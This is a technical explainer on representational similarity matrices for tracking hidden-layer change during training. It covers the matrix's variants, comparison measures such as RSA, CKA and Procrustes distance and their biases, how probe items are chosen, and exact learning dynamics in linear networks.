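# Representational similarity matrices for tracking how hidden layers change during training

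## What a representational similarity matrix shows about a hidden layer

A representational similarity matrix (RSM) is a table of the similarities between a neural network's internal responses to different inputs. It has one row and one column for each chosen input, and the cell in row i and column j holds the similarity between the network's responses to inputs i and j. Neuroscientists make the same table from brain recordings. Researchers who study learning compute it repeatedly while a network trains, because it shows which inputs the network has come to represent more similarly and which less similarly, without requiring them to know what any single neuron does.

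An artificial neural network is a chain of layers made of units, or neurons, each of which holds a number called its activation. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the last holds the output, such as a score for each possible label. The layers in between are the hidden layers. A hidden unit multiplies each activation in the layer below by a number called a weight, adds the results, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues study about the simplest network that still has a hidden layer. It has no nonlinear function, so an input x produces the hidden activity W1 x and the output W2 W1 x, where W1 and W2 are the two tables of weights.

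Training changes the weights, which typically start at random values. The standard method, gradient descent, measures the error of the outputs on the training examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment during training. To follow a hidden layer through training, a researcher runs a fixed list of inputs, the probe set, through each checkpoint and stores the hidden activity. The activity for one input is a list of numbers, one per hidden unit, called the activation vector or activity pattern.

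### The matrix and its smallest case

Put the activation vectors for all n items of the probe set side by side as the columns of a matrix H. With N hidden units, H has N rows and n columns. The RSM is then

H^T H,

where H^T is H with its rows and columns exchanged. The entry for items i and j is the inner product of their two columns, which means multiplying the two patterns unit by unit and adding up the products. It is large when the same units respond strongly to both items. It is zero when no unit responds to both, or when positive and negative products cancel.

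For example, suppose item a evokes the pattern (2, 0, 1) across three hidden units, and item b evokes (0, 1, 1). The inner product of a with itself is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, of b with itself is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and of a with b is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal holds the squared lengths of the patterns. The table is symmetric, so n items give n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers, three in this case. The off-diagonal 1 comes entirely from the third unit, the only one that responds to both items. Dividing this 1 by the product of the two lengths, √5 and √2, gives the cosine of the angle between the patterns, 0.32. A cosine of 1 would mean the patterns point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 would mean they are at right angles.

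### Versions of the matrix

Authors use the name RSM for several tables, which differ in what they do to the patterns before or after the multiplication. The choice matters more than one might expect. These are the values that the common versions give for the single pair a and b:

| Version | Value for a and b | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 1 | only the orientation of the patterns as a group |
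| Inner product, centred over items | −1.25 | also the average pattern that all items share |
| Cosine | 0.32 | also the length of each pattern |
| Correlation | −0.87 | also the length of each pattern and its mean activity |
| Squared distance | 5 | also the position of the zero point |

"Centring" has two meanings here, and they are easy to confuse. Centring over items subtracts the average column of H from every column. The average of a and b is (1, 0.5, 1), which leaves (1, −0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5, 0), with an inner product of −1.25. This removes whatever activity all the items evoke in common. (With only two items the centred patterns are always exact opposites, so the minus sign means nothing in this example. With fifty items it would.)

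Centring over units subtracts each pattern's mean activity from it. Item a has a mean of 1 and item b of 2/3, which leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Dividing their inner product by the product of their lengths gives the Pearson correlation, −0.87. The two patterns are therefore mildly similar by cosine but nearly opposite by correlation. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, prefer to keep the mean because a neuron reading out the layer can use any difference between patterns, and some features, such as the intensity of a stimulus, may show up mainly in the average level of activity.

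The scale of activations can also change during training. If every activation in the layer doubles, the inner products grow fourfold, but cosines and correlations don't change. So if a network's activation patterns only get longer, the raw matrix of inner products changes while the cosine matrix stays constant. Theorists mostly use the raw matrix, and "RSM" without a qualifier means H^T H.

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) has distances in place of similarities, so its diagonal is zero. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as capturing which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. One common choice of distance is 1 minus the correlation, which is 1.87 for a and b. Another is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the two diagonal entries of the RSM minus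 twice the off-diagonal one, or 5 + 2 − 2 = 5. The raw RSM can't be recovered from Euclidean distances, because adding the same vector to every pattern changes the inner products but not the distances. The distances do determine the item-centred RSM.

### Why the arrangement of the hidden units drops out

Let Q be any rotation of the N-dimensional space in which the activation vectors lie. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, which in matrix terms means that Q^T Q = I, the identity matrix. Rotating every pattern replaces H by QH, and

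(QH)^T (QH) = H^T Q^T Q H = H^T H.

Reordering the units is the special case where Q is a permutation matrix. Swapping the first two units in the example turns the patterns into (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and the entries are still 5, 1 and 2. Rotating the first two axes of the original patterns by 45 degrees instead gives (1.41, 1.41, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71, 1). The second unit had zero activation for item a and now has the same activation as the first, yet the inner products are still 5, 1 and 2. Conversely, if two layers of the same width have identical RSMs, their patterns differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

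The correlation version has this property only in part. Flipping the sign of the first unit is a reflection, so it leaves the raw RSM and the cosine of 0.32 unchanged, but it changes the correlation between a and b from −0.87 to 0.94. Correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over units, and a reflection or rotation can change that mean. Reordering the units does not change any of the versions.

There is a good reason to want a description that leaves rotations out. If the hidden activity changes from H to QH and the weights of the next layer change from W2 to W2 Q^T, the output is W2 Q^T Q H, which is W2 H, exactly what it was before. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, point out that the responses of single neurons can thus reorganise completely with no effect on behaviour. (In a network with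 nonlinear units, changing the weights below will not generally produce an arbitrary rotation, though it can always reorder the units.)

According to Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, a representational similarity matrix does not show which neuron does what, where the neurons lie in the brain, or whether a few specialised neurons carry a piece of information or the whole population shares it. Finding a single "face neuron" therefore requires a different tool. But they show that if the noise is Gaussian, and independent and equally strong in every channel, the matrix of inner products determines how well any feature of the items can be decoded from the population.

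### Comparing checkpoints and networks of different width

We can compare two networks' RSMs even when their hidden units don't correspond. Networks that start from different random weights have no natural pairing of their units, and if one has 100 hidden units and the other 1,000, a one-to-one pairing is impossible. But if both networks process the same 50 items in the same order, each yields a 50-by-50 RSM with 1,275 separate numbers, which we can compare entry by entry. Wider layers add more terms to each inner product, which is why Zavatone-Veth and colleagues divide by the number of units.

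A change in the RSM between checkpoints reflects only items moving closer together or further apart, or changes in the lengths of their patterns. Units keep their identity within a single training run, so one could also subtract the activations at one checkpoint from those at the next, but that difference may also include a rotation that the next layer can compensate for. Several measures summarize the comparison of two matrices as one number.

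Particular groups of entries are often the most informative. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same hidden layers to navigate a simulated maze, each with a different reinforcement learning algorithm (learning by trial, error and reward). They centred the hidden activity to zero mean, computed the cosine for pairs of maze positions, and averaged the entries for different kinds of equivalent pairs. In the network that learned to predict future reward, positions that play equivalent roles because of the maze's symmetry had similar patterns. In the network that learned its choice of action more directly, positions that call for the same move had similar patterns. Both networks solved the maze, so measuring their success at the task would not have revealed this difference.

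During training, these averages first rose across all pairs, then stayed high only for the pairs that the algorithm in question favours. The characteristic grouping appeared before performance peaked. This timing does not establish that the grouping caused the improvement, but it could not be seen from the error curve or the finished network alone.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked in what sense a mental representation could resemble the thing it represents. They argued that the representation of a square need not itself be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light. They used the term "second-order isomorphism" for this match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations.

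The step to hidden layers came out of a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a concept is its position in a network's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two people, or two networks, have the same concepts, since their spaces may have different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances between the points do. They computed the Euclidean distance between every pair of hidden patterns in each network and correlated the two lists of distances.

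Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted measurements of the light from colour samples into five colour categories. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among networks with 3 to 10 hidden units that received the same form of input, the distances between hidden-layer activations had an average correlation of 0.934 from one network to another. Their correlation with the distances between the raw inputs was only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied the structure of the input into the hidden layer. When these networks were compared with others that received the colours in a very different code, the correlation fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to short training. In an earlier experiment with longer training, the correlations between networks with different input codes were above 0.8 for three of the four codes.

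Neuroscientists had a matching problem too, because the voxels in one person's brain scan do not correspond to a model's units or to another person's voxels. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing dissimilarity matrices instead of matching individual units or voxels, and used this method to relate brain scans of people looking at objects to a range of computational models. The method is named after the paper and is usually called RSA.

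Machine learning researchers had meanwhile arrived at the same matrix through kernel methods. A kernel is a function that returns a similarity for any two inputs, and many classical algorithms need only the matrix of these similarities, not the underlying features. If the features are a hidden layer's activations and the similarity is their inner product, the kernel matrix is the RSM, as Braun and colleagues state explicitly. Results about how kernels behave during training therefore give predictions about RSMs, which experimenters can measure.

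The most basic of those predictions is about whether the matrix changes at all. In rich learning, the hidden representations change to reflect the structure of the task. In lazy learning, they stay close to their initial state while the outputs come to fit the training data, so the RSM looks much the same at the last checkpoint as at the first. Which kind of learning occurs depends largely on the network's initial weights.

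## How matrices from different checkpoints are compared

A training run with 200 checkpoints yields 200 matrices for every hidden layer, far too many to inspect by eye. The usual approach is to reduce each pair of matrices to one number and plot the numbers:

1. Fix the n items of the probe set and their order. Preferably take items from outside the training data, and switch off any random cropping or noise that training adds.
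2. Choose the layers and checkpoints, with the untrained network as checkpoint 0. Logarithmic spacing puts more checkpoints early, when the weights often change fastest.
3. Record the activations H_t at each checkpoint t. An image network has units for every position in the image, and a language model has an activation vector for every word fragment, so decide whether to keep them all, average them or take one.
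4. Build the matrix K_t = H_t^T H_t.
5. Compare pairs of these matrices with a similarity measure.
6. Plot the results, and keep the matrices themselves.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) for step 5, as do many other studies.

### Reading the three usual plots

A checkpoint-by-checkpoint plot is a square heat map in which the cell in row s and column t shows the similarity between K_s and K_t. A uniform block along the diagonal means the matrix hardly changed during that period. A sharp edge between two blocks means it changed quickly, and similarity that fades evenly away from the diagonal means it changed steadily. These patterns also depend on how the checkpoints are spaced, since ten checkpoints saved within a minute of each other will form a block in almost any run.

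A layer-by-layer plot compares all the layers of one network, or of two, at a single checkpoint. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues used such plots in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to find layers that do nothing useful. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and deepened the networks by repeating layers two, four or eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supports their reading of the plot. Some patterns come from the architecture rather than from learning. Residual networks, which add the input of each block of layers to its output, produced a grid because activations after an addition resembled each other and activations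 inside the blocks did not.

The third plot is a curve of the distance between K_t and the initial matrix K_0. If the curve stays near zero while the error falls, learning is lazy. A second curve, measured from the final matrix, shows how early the final arrangement appears. Both curves are useful because a matrix can move away from its initial state without getting closer to its final one. None of the three plots shows which items have moved, so finding that out requires looking at the matrices themselves.

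### RSA correlation, CKA and Procrustes distance

A small example makes the measures easier to compare. Three items evoke these patterns in two hidden units:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint 1** | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| **Checkpoint 2** | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

At checkpoint 1, items b and c are close together and a is farther away. By checkpoint 2, b is close to a instead, and c is farther away. The patterns average to zero across items at both checkpoints, so they are already centred. K is the similarity matrix at checkpoint 1, and L is the one at checkpoint 2. The diagonal of K is 4, 2, 2, and its entries for the pairs ab, ac and bc are −2, −2, 0. The diagonal of L is 2, 2, 4, and its entries for the same pairs are 0, −2, −2.

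**RSA correlation.** RSA lists the entries above the diagonal of each matrix and correlates the two lists:

r = Σ (K_ij − k)(L_ij − l) / √[Σ (K_ij − k)² · Σ (L_ij − l)²], summed over i < j,

where k and l are the means of the two lists. The example gives −0.5. Many researchers apply the same formula to dissimilarities, or replace the entries by their ranks. RSA ignores the diagonal, the overall scale of the matrix, and any constant added to all off-diagonal entries. The pairs that count most are those whose similarity is far from the average.

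**Linear CKA.** CKA first centres each matrix over items, which in matrix form means replacing K by CKC, where C is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every cell. It then multiplies the matrices entry by entry, diagonal included, and normalises:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²), summed over all i and j.

In the example this is 28 / √(40 · 40) = 0.70. The diagonal contributes 20 of the 28, which is a large part of why CKA comes out high for two matrices that RSA scores at −0.5. (They can disagree in the same way for a linear network that learns just four items.)

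The same number follows from the units instead of the items. Because both matrices are symmetric, the sum of K_ij L_ij is the trace of KL, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries. A trace does not change when the first factor of a product moves to the end or the last to the front, so for centred activations H1 and H2,

tr(KL) = tr(H1^T H1 H2^T H2) = tr(H2 H1^T H1 H2^T) = ‖H1 H2^T‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of H1 H2^T is the inner product, over items, of one unit from checkpoint 1 with one from checkpoint 2. In the example they are 3, 3, 3 and −1, whose squares add up to 28 again. The denominator changes in the same way, which gives the feature form:

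CKA = ‖H1 H2^T‖² / (‖H1 H1^T‖ · ‖H2 H2^T‖).

With 50,000 items and 500 units, the feature form needs tables of 250,000 entries where the item form needs 2.5 billion.

**Procrustes distance.** This measure rotates or reflects one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible, and reports what remains:

d² = min over Q of ‖H1 − Q H2‖² = ‖H1‖² + ‖H2‖² − 2‖H1 H2^T‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. (If one layer is narrower, add silent units to it.) Before alignment, the patterns in the example are 3.46 apart. The best alignment brings this down to 1.26. Procrustes distance is zero only when the centred patterns match up to a rotation or reflection. It keeps the overall scale, unless one first divides each H by its norm.

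All three measures ignore rotations if the matrices hold inner products, and CKA and Procrustes distance on centred activations also ignore a shift common to all patterns. They differ in how strongly they favour the directions along which the activity varies most. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA with the eigenvectors u_i and v_j of the two centred matrices and their eigenvalues λ_i and μ_j, which measure the variance along each direction:

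CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² · Σ μ_j²).

Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 10 and another with variance 1. The first contributes 100 times as much as the second to the numerator of CKA, but only 10 times as much to the matching term in Procrustes distance.

Some measures go further and ignore any stretching of the activation space, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does by weighting all directions equally. Kornblith and colleagues prove that this fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are items, because every such measure then gives the same score to all layers of full rank. They also trained ten 10-layer image networks from different random weights and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, the most similar layer was the one at the same depth in 99.3% of cases, compared with 45.4% for linear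 regression and at most 15.1% for the variants of CCA. The gap was much smaller in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where every measure did reasonably well.

### Too few items or too few neurons

CKA is biased upwards when there are few items and many units. The diagonal is responsible, since it compares each item with itself and is large in any network. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for unrelated random activations, with n items and layers of N1 and N2 units:

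CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (n + 1)/N1) (1 + (n + 1)/N2)].

For two layers of 1,000 units, this gives 0.95 with 50 items and 0.09 with 10,000. A CKA of 0.95 between two checkpoints may therefore be very weak evidence that their representations are similar. The bias also depends on width, so CKA can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to what they represent.

Murphy and colleagues found the problem in real data when they compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. The recordings came from fMRI (which tracks blood flow) and MEG (which tracks magnetic fields). Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs did not lower the MEG scores.

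The standard remedy is debiased CKA. It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and replaces the sum in the numerator by

[Σ K_ij L_ij + (Σ K_ij)(Σ L_ij) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · Σ k_i l_i] / (n(n − 3)),

where k_i and l_i are now the row sums, and it makes the same replacement in the two terms of the denominator. The formula needs at least four items, so the three-item example has no debiased value. Debiased CKA can be negative. In Murphy and colleagues' data it was zero for random and shuffled recordings, slightly positive for the real fMRI data, and still zero for the MEG data.

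Shuffling is an easy check to add to any study. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs, with 25,000 items and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. Scores from many shuffles can also be used to calibrate the ordinary measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for CKA and gets nearly the same values as the debiased formula. Calibration by shuffling also works for measures that have no debiased formula.

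The number of items needed depends on the measure. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilized at 10,000 photographs, ten from each of 1,000 classes. A version of CKA that mainly counts each item's nearest neighbours needed 30,000. These numbers apply when the probe set is a sample from a larger set. If a toy task has only eight items and the probe set includes them all, there is no sampling error over items, but unrelated matrices will still score well above zero.

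Neuroscientists also record only some of the neurons. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues argue that this is often harmless, because each entry of the matrix is an average over neurons and a random sample estimates it well. The sample can contain different neurons each day. They assume that the neurons are statistically interchangeable, and they leave open how many one has to record.

Missing neurons do bias CKA, however. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), one part of the bias shrinks as the number of items grows, and another as the number of neurons grows. The usual debiasing removes only the item part from the sums inside CKA. The paper's estimator also removes the neuron part by skipping every term that pairs a neuron with itself. Some bias remains because CKA divides by the square root of estimated quantities. In *Centered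 Kernel Distance* (2026), Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance can be completely unbiased.

One recommended measure for small samples is a relative of CKA, the squared distance between the two centred matrices after each is divided by its number of neurons. It has an unbiased estimator, whose variance is at most a constant times D·ε + ε², where D is the true squared distance and ε = 1/M + 1/N1 + 1/N2 for M items and N1 and N2 neurons. With 1,000 items and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many items would reduce it only to 0.020, while ten times as many neurons would reduce it to 0.003. The rate at which the bound shrinks does not depend on the number of dimensions in the stimulus space, which is useful for work with natural images.

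### A few items that decide the score, and missing baselines

CKA can be unreliable even with large samples. Davari and colleagues, as summarised by Murphy and colleagues, showed that one can raise or lower CKA almost at will by moving a subset of the patterns, without changing how the network behaves.

The reason is the weighting by variance. For example, a layer might have 50 hidden units, each responding with activation 1 to a different one of 50 items, and a spare unit that the next layer ignores. If the spare unit starts responding to a single item, the output doesn't change, but the CKA between the old and new matrices falls from 1 to 0.21 at an activation of 10 and approaches 1/7 as the activation grows. CKA can also be close to 1 for two otherwise unrelated layers if both respond very strongly to the same item.

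A simple safeguard is to recompute the score with random subsets of items left out and check whether it changes sharply. In RSA, using ranks instead of raw values limits the influence of extreme entries. Applying one matrix to the eigenvectors of the other shows which directions the two share. When Kornblith and colleagues did this for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the matrices agreed only along the directions of largest variance. The second-to-last layer had about ten of these directions, the same as the number of classes.

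Even a reliable CKA of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two networks that see the same photographs will have somewhat similar matrices before they have learned anything, because some pairs of photographs are more alike than others. Kornblith and colleagues therefore included untrained networks when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. In the early layers, the trained networks were much more similar to each other than to the untrained ones. For a single run, checkpoint 0 is the baseline, and comparing it with a few other untrained networks shows how much the matrix varies with the random starting weights alone.

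### The choice of probe items

If every animal in a probe set stands on grass and every vehicle on tarmac, a network that recognises animals and one that recognises the colour green will produce the same two blocks in their matrices. Adding some vehicles on grass, rather than more items of the same kind, will help distinguish the two networks. Computing the matrix of the raw inputs, as Laakso and Cottrell did for their colour samples, is also useful for seeing how much of the structure was already in the inputs. Some researchers subtract the part of each matrix that input similarity predicts.

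Correlated items make different networks look alike. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe the opposite error, in which networks that do the same thing look different. Their simplest case has four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions θ_i are 90 degrees apart, and neuron i responds to a direction x with cos(x − θ_i), or with zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all the preferred directions by an offset φ doesn't change what the neurons encode. Subtracting the responses of opposite neurons gives the sine and cosine of x − φ, so a linear readout recovers the direction exactly for any φ.

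The similarity matrix changes with φ. For four stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the diagonal entries are 1, the entries for opposite stimuli are 0, and the entries for neighbouring stimuli are sin φ cos φ. At φ = 0, each stimulus activates one neuron and all off-diagonal entries are 0. At φ = 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally and the entries for neighbouring stimuli are 0.5. CKA between these two equivalent codes is 0.82. RSA is undefined because the off-diagonal entries of the first matrix are all the same.

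Turning the preferred directions does not rotate or reflect the patterns in the four-dimensional activation space, so the inner products between patterns may change.

More neurons reduce the effect. If n is a multiple of 4 and each neuron still responds to half the circle, the entries (now cosines) vary with φ by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. More neurons are needed if they are narrowly tuned. The matrix can still vary in a wide layer. In networks of 15 hidden neurons that learned to reproduce their input, noisy gradient descent aligned the neurons into four groups. The offset and the matrix then kept drifting as training continued. A penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons, and separate runs ended with different matrices.

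Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 such networks on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their offsets grew (r = −0.91), although the offset had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (r = 0.03). The matrices of three standard pretrained vision models also changed with the starting angle of the rotated images. This is weaker evidence because those models need not treat all rotations as equivalent, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present it only as proof that the effect can occur.

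The offset is irrelevant only if the task treats all directions alike, so it matters if, for example, north has a special meaning. When the symmetry is known and the probe items cover it evenly, one can shift the rows and columns of one matrix together until it best matches the other. There is no general remedy yet for unknown symmetries, so if a matrix keeps changing while the error stays flat, the network may or may not still be learning something.

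### Which measures track behaviour

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of their six tests check whether networks with less similar representations also behave less similarly. For each, they trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, computed the similarity of the last hidden layer for all 45 pairs, and correlated this similarity with the difference in the networks' accuracy or output probabilities. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure ranks the pairs perfectly. The table gives results for two language models (BERT and the larger SmolLM2) that classify film reviews, and two image networks (ResNet18 and VGG19) that classify photographs. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports the values for SmolLM2 and VGG19.

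| Network | Difference in | CKA | RSA | Procrustes (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| BERT | outputs | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM2 | accuracy | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| SmolLM2 | outputs | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| ResNet18 | accuracy | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ResNet18 | outputs | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | accuracy | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.03 |

These correlations are modest, and some have the wrong sign. However, networks that differ only in their seed usually reach similar accuracy, so there is little variation to predict.

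The measures were better at distinguishing networks that were deliberately trained differently, at least for images. CKA perfectly separated ResNet18 networks by the share of random labels in their training data, and by how far they could rely on an artificial shortcut in the images. For BERT, CKA scored only 0.59 and 0.38 on the same two tests, where 1 is perfect. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

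Small choices in preparing the activations, such as whether to normalise their overall scale, also matter. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes distance both ways. For one graph network, its correlation with differences in output was 0.63 with normalisation and −0.18 without it. The distance was better at separating BERT models by the share of random labels in their training data when the scale was not normalised, scoring 0.86 against 0.49.

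All of these results concern the last hidden layer of finished networks, so they are weak evidence about whether a change between two checkpoints of one run matters for behaviour. Using only one layer may also explain some of the weak correlations. Khandait and Gerken turned the similarity matrices of several layers into tables of transition probabilities, multiplied these together, and applied CKA to the products. This raised the correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.17 for ResNet18. Layers spread over the whole network worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for individual outputs. Someone who doesn't know in advance which layers to combine should probably expect a smaller gain.

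## Computing the matrix from the weights of a linear network

Comparing the RSMs from two checkpoints shows how much the hidden layer has changed, but not what caused the change. For a linear network with one hidden layer, an exact theory lets one calculate the RSM at any later moment of training from the initial weights and the task, without simulating the steps in between.

### From the weights to the matrix

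Let X be the matrix with one column per item. The hidden activity is H = W1 X, so

RSM = H^T H = (W1 X)^T (W1 X) = X^T W1^T W1 X.

The similarity matrix depends on the weights only through W1^T W1, which has one row and one column per input unit. Its entry for input units i and j is the inner product of the weights from i to the hidden layer and those from j. The literature calls these entries weight correlations, although they are not normalised.

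For example, take two input units and three hidden units, and let the columns of W1 be (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the patterns of items a and b in the report's first example. If item a activates only the first input unit and item b only the second, W1^T W1 is the RSM from that example, with 5 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Now add an item c that activates both input units. The formula gives c a similarity of 5 + 1 = 6 to a, 1 + 2 = 3 to b, and 5 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 9 to itself. Direct calculation gives the same values, since c evokes the pattern (2, 1, 2), whose inner products with the three patterns are 6, 3 and 9.

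W1^T W1 is therefore enough to calculate the RSM for any probe set, including items that never appeared in training. It also stays small when the hidden layer is large. With two input units and 1,000 hidden units, W1 has 2,000 weights, but W1^T W1 has only three independent entries.

### The matrix on the output side

Braun and colleagues define a second similarity matrix, which depends on the weights above the hidden layer. The derivation starts from the smallest hidden activity that the output weights W2 would map to the targets.

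Put the targets in the columns of a matrix Y. Any hidden activity with W2 H = Y produces them, and there are usually many solutions because one can add activity that W2 maps to zero. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is H = W2^+ Y, where W2^+ is the pseudoinverse of W2, a matrix that undoes W2 as far as possible and adds nothing that W2 would ignore. Its inner products are

H^T H = Y^T (W2^+)^T W2^+ Y = Y^T (W2 W2^T)^+ Y.

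Suppose the output layer in the example copies the first two hidden units and gives the third zero weight. Items a and b then produce the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 1). If these are also the targets, the smallest hidden activity that produces them is (2, 0, 0) for a and (0, 1, 0) for b. The output-side matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 off it, while the RSM has 5 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The third hidden unit adds the extra 1 in every cell. Whenever a network fits its targets, the RSM equals the output-side matrix plus the inner products of the hidden activity that doesn't affect the output.

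### Stacking the weights

Kenji Fukumizu introduced a way to follow both sides at once in 1998, and Braun and colleagues build on it. Stack W1^T on top of W2 and call the result Q. (This Q has nothing to do with the rotation Q used earlier.) Each row of Q belongs to one input or output unit and lists its weights to or from the hidden layer. The product QQ^T then has four blocks:

| | Input units | Output units |
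|---|---|---|
| **Input units** | W1^T W1 | W1^T W2^T |
| **Output units** | W2 W1 | W2 W2^T |

The upper left block determines the RSM, and the lower right block determines the output-side matrix. The other two blocks are W2 W1, which maps the network's inputs to its outputs, and the transpose of W2 W1.

Rotating the hidden layer by R replaces W1 with R W1 and W2 with W2 R^T, which leaves all four blocks of QQ^T unchanged. QQ^T therefore determines the weights only up to a rotation, which can change during training. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) show in *From Lazy to Rich* how to recover the weights up to this rotation when the weights satisfy a balance condition and W2 W1 has full rank.

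### An equation for the four blocks

Suppose that training minimises the squared error by gradient descent on the whole training set, in steps so small that the weights change continuously. Suppose also that the inputs are white, meaning that the average of x x^T over the training set is the identity matrix. Let M be the average of y x^T, where y is the target for input x. M is then the linear map that fits the targets best, and E = M − W2 W1 is the network's remaining error. The weights obey

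τ dW1/dt = W2^T E and τ dW2/dt = E W1^T,

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Write A for W1^T W1, B for W2 W2^T and P for W2 W1. The product rule gives

τ dA/dt = E^T P + P^T E,

τ dP/dt = E A + B E,

τ dB/dt = E P^T + P E^T.

The right-hand sides contain only the blocks and the fixed matrix M, so the current blocks determine all future ones. Two networks that start with the same blocks will therefore have the same RSM throughout training, even if their weights differ. This makes the blocks easier to follow than the weights. A network with two inputs, two outputs and 1,000 hidden units has 4,000 weights, but QQ^T has only 10 distinct entries.

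One more assumption makes the equations solvable. The weights are balanced if W1 W1^T = W2^T W2, which implies among other things that the weights into each hidden unit have the same sum of squares as the weights out of it. Then P^T P = A² and P P^T = B². Using these identities to replace half of the quadratic terms for A and B combines the three equations into one:

τ d(QQ^T)/dt = F QQ^T + QQ^T F − (QQ^T)².

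Here F has M in its lower left block, M^T in its upper right block, and zeros elsewhere. The first two terms make the weight correlations grow in the directions that the task requires, and the squared term limits the growth.

The equation for QQ^T is a matrix Riccati equation. The standard way to solve it is to write QQ^T as G D^−1, where G and D obey τ dG/dt = F G and τ dD/dt = G − F D. These equations are linear, so matrix exponentials solve them. The equations for the weights are cubic, so they are not Riccati equations.

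### The exact solution

With Q0 for the initial weights, the solution that Braun and colleagues start from is

QQ^T(t) = e^(Ft/τ) Q0 [I + ½ Q0^T (e^(Ft/τ) F^−1 e^(Ft/τ) − F^−1) Q0]^−1 Q0^T e^(Ft/τ).

The outer factors amplify part of the initial weights. The singular value decomposition M = U S V^T splits M into modes, each with an input direction v (a column of V), an output direction u (a column of U) and a strength s. A network that has learned a mode responds to the input v with the output s·u. For each mode, F has one eigenvector that stacks v on top of u, with eigenvalue s, and another that stacks v on top of −u, with eigenvalue −s. The factor e^(Ft/τ) therefore amplifies the part of the initial weights that already maps v towards u and shrinks the part that maps v towards −u.

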